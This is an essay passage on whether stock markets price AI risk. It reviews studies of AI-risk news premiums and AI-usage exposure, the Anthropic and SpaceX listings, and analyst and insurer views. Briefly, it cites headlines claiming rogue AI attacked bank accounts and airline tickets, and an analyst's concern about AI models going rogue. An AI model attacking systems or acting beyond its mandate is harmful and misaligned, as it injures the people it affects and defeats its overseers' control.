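1. From 387,051 articles published between 2016 and 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term for AI and one for risk.
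2. Software grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 topics. Shen read 20 leading articles on each topic and kept the 14 topics where at least five articles described a harm from AI.
3. Software compared the vocabulary of each topic with definitions from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven domains. Only four domains matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm.
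4. Shen measured how much news each of the four domains received each day, removed the predictable part, and estimated how strongly each share moved with the surprises.
5. Every month Shen sorted the shares into five groups by this sensitivity and compared the next month's returns of the most and least sensitive groups.

Only misinformation carried a reliable premium. The shares that rose most with surprises in this kind of news returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the others, or roughly 6% to 7% a year, after allowing for the market and other standard influences on returns. A second test, using individual shares instead of groups, gave a positive and statistically significant premium in all 30 versions. The premium also appeared in data from before ChatGPT's release.

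The evidence from the groups is weaker than this suggests. Before the adjustments, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Shen varied the method, only 24 of 75 adjusted differences were significant, even at the lenient 10% level. By the month when Shen measured returns, the gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups had also shrunk to about 5% of its size when Shen formed them. Much of the original gap was therefore probably noise, and it is hard to see why investors would demand 6% a year for the small exposure that remained.

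### Why "misinformation" may mean policy

The misinformation measure comes from a single news topic, whose most common words include "trump", "president", "tiktok", "election" and "policy". The measure peaked when governments acted on AI, such as when the EU passed its AI Act and the White House issued an executive order. Shen therefore thinks it tracks how clear AI policy is. On this reading, investors want a higher return for holding shares that do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they become less clear.

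The direction of the premium supports this. If more of this news meant more harm from misinformation, shares that rose with it would work like insurance and should earn *lower* returns. Companies with high sensitivity also tended to grow their assets quickly, and such companies have more to lose from unclear rules.

But Shen settled on the policy explanation after seeing which events had moved the measure. News of a planned law can also leave companies less sure of what they will have to do. Surprises in the measure were almost uncorrelated with changes in a standard index of economic policy uncertainty, though that index covers far more than AI.

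### What the study can say about misuse and safety

News about misuse had no reliable premium. The estimated difference in returns was 0.42% to 0.47% a month after adjustment, nearly as large as for misinformation, but it varied too much to rule out zero. None of the tests on individual shares showed a significant premium either.

The measure also fits catastrophic misuse poorly. Of the two topics that counted entirely as misuse, one was about war and drones, and the other had "student", "school" and "university" among its most common words. The cybersecurity topic counted entirely as privacy and security. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether investors worry that a model will help someone build a biological weapon.

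The study had no measure of AI system safety, the domain that includes severe failures of AI systems. The newspaper did cover the subject, with headlines such as "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", but the software matched whole topics to the catalogue, and the vocabulary of every topic was closer to another domain. The study therefore doesn't show whether investors care about safety. Comparing shares also couldn't reveal fear of extinction, because extinction threatens them all equally.

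### Shares that rise with the use of AI

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured exposure to the growth of AI rather than to its risks. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. The records cover 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure and estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with it.

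Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.60 percentage points a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth. The difference stayed significant after the researchers controlled for the returns of technology and semiconductor shares. It was larger when they measured use of the leading closed models rather than models with downloadable weights.

This probably happened because investors kept learning that AI would bring these companies more money than they had expected. Borri and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with this explanation, and they caution that their data cover an early and fast-moving period. At about 31 percentage points a year, the extra return is far too large to be a reward for bearing AI risk. If investors demanded that much extra to hold the invented $1 trillion developer from earlier sections, the developer would be worth only about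 $113 billion.

Model releases are a more direct test because each one is news about both revenue and danger. In the five days around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment, which is only weakly significant. On balance, investors seem to have treated releases as good news for these companies. But retailers were among the most exposed companies, and a retailer can profit from a better model without being liable for what the model does elsewhere. Anthropic was not in the sample because its shares did not yet trade.

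Neither study used anything that companies had written about their risks, so neither can show whether a warning affects a share price.

### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic's last funding round before it filed for an IPO valued it at $965 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026). The company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On November 18, it sold 980 million at $83, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, 55% more than the funding round. If the $1.5 trillion includes the newly issued shares, as such figures usually do, about $107 billion of the increase was new cash, with $81 billion coming from the offering and $26 billion from partners such as Google and Nvidia.

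Valuations in the press are hard to compare. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value, $1.3 trillion, at a higher share price, $97. The two valuations imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, presumably because only the larger count includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. On the smaller count, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, only 15% more than in the funding round. Private valuations normally use the larger count, so the 55% increase is probably the fairer comparison, but an argument about how investors reacted to the offering should not depend on which count a journalist used.

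Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). On November 25 they touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price. They gained 11% on November 27, while the index rose 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026), and another 16% on the next trading day (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

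Anthropic's shares had reached a record close of $121.04 by December 3, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). The next morning they rose to $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

快科技 attributes the price swings partly to how few of the shares were available to trade. The offering sold about 5% of the company's shares, by the larger count, and traders had exchanged 2.3 billion shares by early December, more than twice the number sold. A German report, *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push the price up further, because funds that track the index must buy the shares.

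The warnings in the prospectus did not change after trading began, so they cannot explain these swings. The swings would also hide any effect the warnings had. If the warnings had lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the effect would have been 83 cents a share. Between November 25 and December 3, the price moved by $47, nearly 57 times as much.

### SpaceX's offering

SpaceX, which wrote far less about catastrophic AI risk, sold shares in June at $135 each, valuing the company at $1.77 trillion. The shares rose steeply at first, but on June 23 they briefly dropped to $147.11, erasing their gains since trading began (Combs, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*). On July 15 they fell below the offer price for the first time, reaching $134 (The Straits Times, 2026, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price*). A day later they were 40% below their peak (ABC News,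 2026, *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?*). On August 5 they fell by nearly 13% in early trading, a loss of $210 billion in market value, according to 每日经济新闻.

The Straits Times attributed SpaceX's July decline to profit-taking, doubts about the valuation, and $25 billion of new bonds to pay for AI and other technology. None of these reasons concerns harm that Grok might cause.

The comparison between the two companies depends on the date. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week, whereas SpaceX's took about a month. By December 3, Anthropic's shares were trading 46% above their offer price. An investor might therefore have concluded on November 25 that candid warnings hurt a company, and on December 3 that they help.

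### Why the offerings do not isolate the warnings

The warnings in the prospectus were mostly familiar, but the financial results contained much more new information. Oreskovic reports that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The net loss was $104 billion, mostly because of how the company accounted for notes that convert into shares. Investors who changed their bids after reading the filing were reacting to both the warnings and the financial results.

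The offer price doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings either. The banks knew what the warnings said when they chose the range of $70 to $78, so the final price of $83 means demand was stronger than they expected. The warnings may have worried investors less than the banks expected, but investors may also have liked the revenue or wanted a scarce kind of share, since Anthropic was the first company to list whose main business is building frontier models. Stan reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

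The wider market was also moving, as investors worried about a change of leadership at the chipmaker Nvidia and public opposition to data centers. If Anthropic had listed a month earlier with the same prospectus, its share price might have been quite different.

Even in a calm market, a researcher could not isolate the effect of the warnings, because that requires knowing what the same shares would have sold for on the same day without them. SpaceX is a poor substitute for this comparison because it listed five months earlier and also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

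### Amazon, Google and other indirect evidence

Anthropic's shares were not trading when it published its prospectus on October 26, but those of its largest corporate backers, Amazon and Google, were. The two companies together hold more than a quarter of Anthropic (Seyfferth 2026, *Amazon und Google halten künftig über 25 Prozent an Anthropic*). If the prospectus's warnings changed what investors thought Anthropic was worth, Amazon's and Google's share prices should have moved.

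Any movement in the share prices of Anthropic's backers would probably be too small to detect. Suppose that Amazon and Google each own an eighth of Anthropic and are each worth $4 trillion, and that the warnings cut Anthropic's value by 5%, or $75 billion. Each backer would lose about $9 billion, or 0.23% of its value. If the estimate of a backer's abnormal return is off by 1.5 percentage points on a typical day, Anthropic would have to lose nearly two-thirds of its value before the effect stood out clearly.

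The filing contained other news for Anthropic's backers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Google has an option to buy Anthropic shares and that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. Amazon's investors could easily have cared more about that promise than about any warning.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. His resignation would be a cleaner event to study because no financial accounts were released with it. A researcher could compare the returns of Amazon and Google on that day with those of large technology companies that had no stake in Anthropic. But the effect would again be diluted, and it would be hard to interpret because investors learned one employee's view, and many already knew that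 others at the company held similar views.

Incidents may be more informative, since they show what AI systems have done. Anthropic priced its shares during a week of alarming headlines. One in *Fortune*, beside Oreskovic's article, said the White House was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. Another said four major US systems had broken in six days. The headlines do not establish that AI caused the failures. Still, investors who read them paid more for Anthropic's shares than the planned range. They may have thought the company's models were not to blame, or that banks and airlines would buy more AI to defend themselves.

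Similarly, Anthropic's shares reached a new high on December 3, after news that AI had advanced in breaking cryptography. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that investors were also considering US agencies' assurance that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had just fallen more than 8%, and 每日经济新闻 asked in a headline how far AI and quantum computing threatened it.

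This fits the idea that investors treat a dangerous capability as a sign of a valuable model, while the owners of whatever the model threatens bear the loss. But it is only one episode, Anthropic's shares had already been rising for days, and investors may have been responding to the agencies' assurance instead. Because a single incident chosen after the fact can support almost any explanation, a fair test would collect all the incidents disclosed over a year or two and compare the developer responsible with its rivals each time.

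### How analysts and insurers put a price on the danger

Share prices also depend on what analysts include in their forecasts. Before the prospectus came out, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, called AI models going rogue "a real investment risk" in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He treated it as an operational problem that grows as companies give AI agents more freedom and access. It could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower releases and a loss of customers' trust. Rolfes wanted the prospectus to describe serious safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and he wanted to know whether stronger safeguards would delay products.

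Rolfes left safety out when assessing what Anthropic was worth, and gave no estimate of its financial value. To justify a reported target of $2 trillion, Anthropic would have to turn heavy use into lasting revenue, keep its customers, produce cash after paying for computing power, and raise its gross margin from an estimated 44% to 70%. On annual revenue of $200 billion, roughly the 2028 projection Rolfes cited, the higher margin would add $52 billion a year in gross profit.

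Treating danger as an operating cost makes sense for incidents that a company survives. An analyst can allow for a few lawsuits or a delayed model by lowering the profit margin in the forecast. But the margin does not reflect a small yearly chance that the company ceases to exist, which could affect a fast-growing company's value more than several points of margin. One interview cannot show how most analysts handle this. If many follow the same approach, a better account of ordinary incidents would change their valuations more than a warning about extinction would.

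An insurance premium is in one respect a better guide to risk than a share price, because the insurer promises to pay for harm to other people. Suppose a developer pays $15 million a year for $500 million of liability cover, and the insurer keeps a third of the premium for its expenses and profit. The remaining $10 million would cover a 2% yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. If the insurer raised the premium after reading a new safety report, the increase would be an estimate of the added danger the insurer saw.

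Insurance premiums are also an imperfect measure of risk. The policy covers losses only up to $500 million, so the premium is the same whether the insurer fears an accident that costs $1 billion or one that costs $1 trillion. If the insurer excludes AI incidents, there is no price for that risk. An exclusion might mean that the insurer thinks a disaster is likely, but it might equally mean that the insurer doesn't know how likely one is and prefers not to guess.

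### What would identify an effect

The most promising comparison is between rivals that pose similar dangers but disclose them differently. Suppose outside testers find that two listed developers have equally capable models and equally good safeguards. One has published its failures in detail, while the other has written only that its models may behave unexpectedly. A third company's model then causes an accident, and the first developer's shares fall 8% while the second's fall 12%. The four-point difference is an estimate of the value of the more detailed disclosure.

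The studies of oil and chemical companies had no independent measure of how well prepared each company was. Such a measure may become available for AI developers, which increasingly let outsiders test their models. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan, and would be a closer match for Anthropic than SpaceX is. Comparing two companies after one accident would still not show that preparedness accounted for the four points, since any other difference between the companies could explain them.

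Researchers could also look for filings that change only the risk warning. An amended IPO prospectus could add a paragraph about loss of control without changing the accounts, but the shares would not yet be trading. Quarterly reports from listed companies are a close substitute, because many companies announce their results before filing the full report, so investors have already reacted to the results when the new risk factors appear.

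The SEC records the time it receives each filing, so a researcher can study price movements over minutes instead of days. If a share's unexplained movement is typically 3 percentage points a day, it is about 0.8 points in half an hour, and an effect of around 1.7% would stand out after a single filing. But few investors can find and understand a new paragraph in a long document within half an hour, and trading software that reacts in time might respond to the wrong words.

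When SEC staff ask a company to add a missing risk to its filings, the new warning could help researchers separate the effect of disclosure on the share price from the effect of the danger itself. The timing of the warning depends on a government review rather than on a failed test inside the company, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence.

To estimate how warnings of catastrophe affect a company's valuation, researchers could randomly assign professional investors to read its prospectus with or without those warnings, then ask what they would pay for the shares. It would help to use a company the investors did not recognize, because anyone who recognized Anthropic would already know about the danger, whichever version they read.
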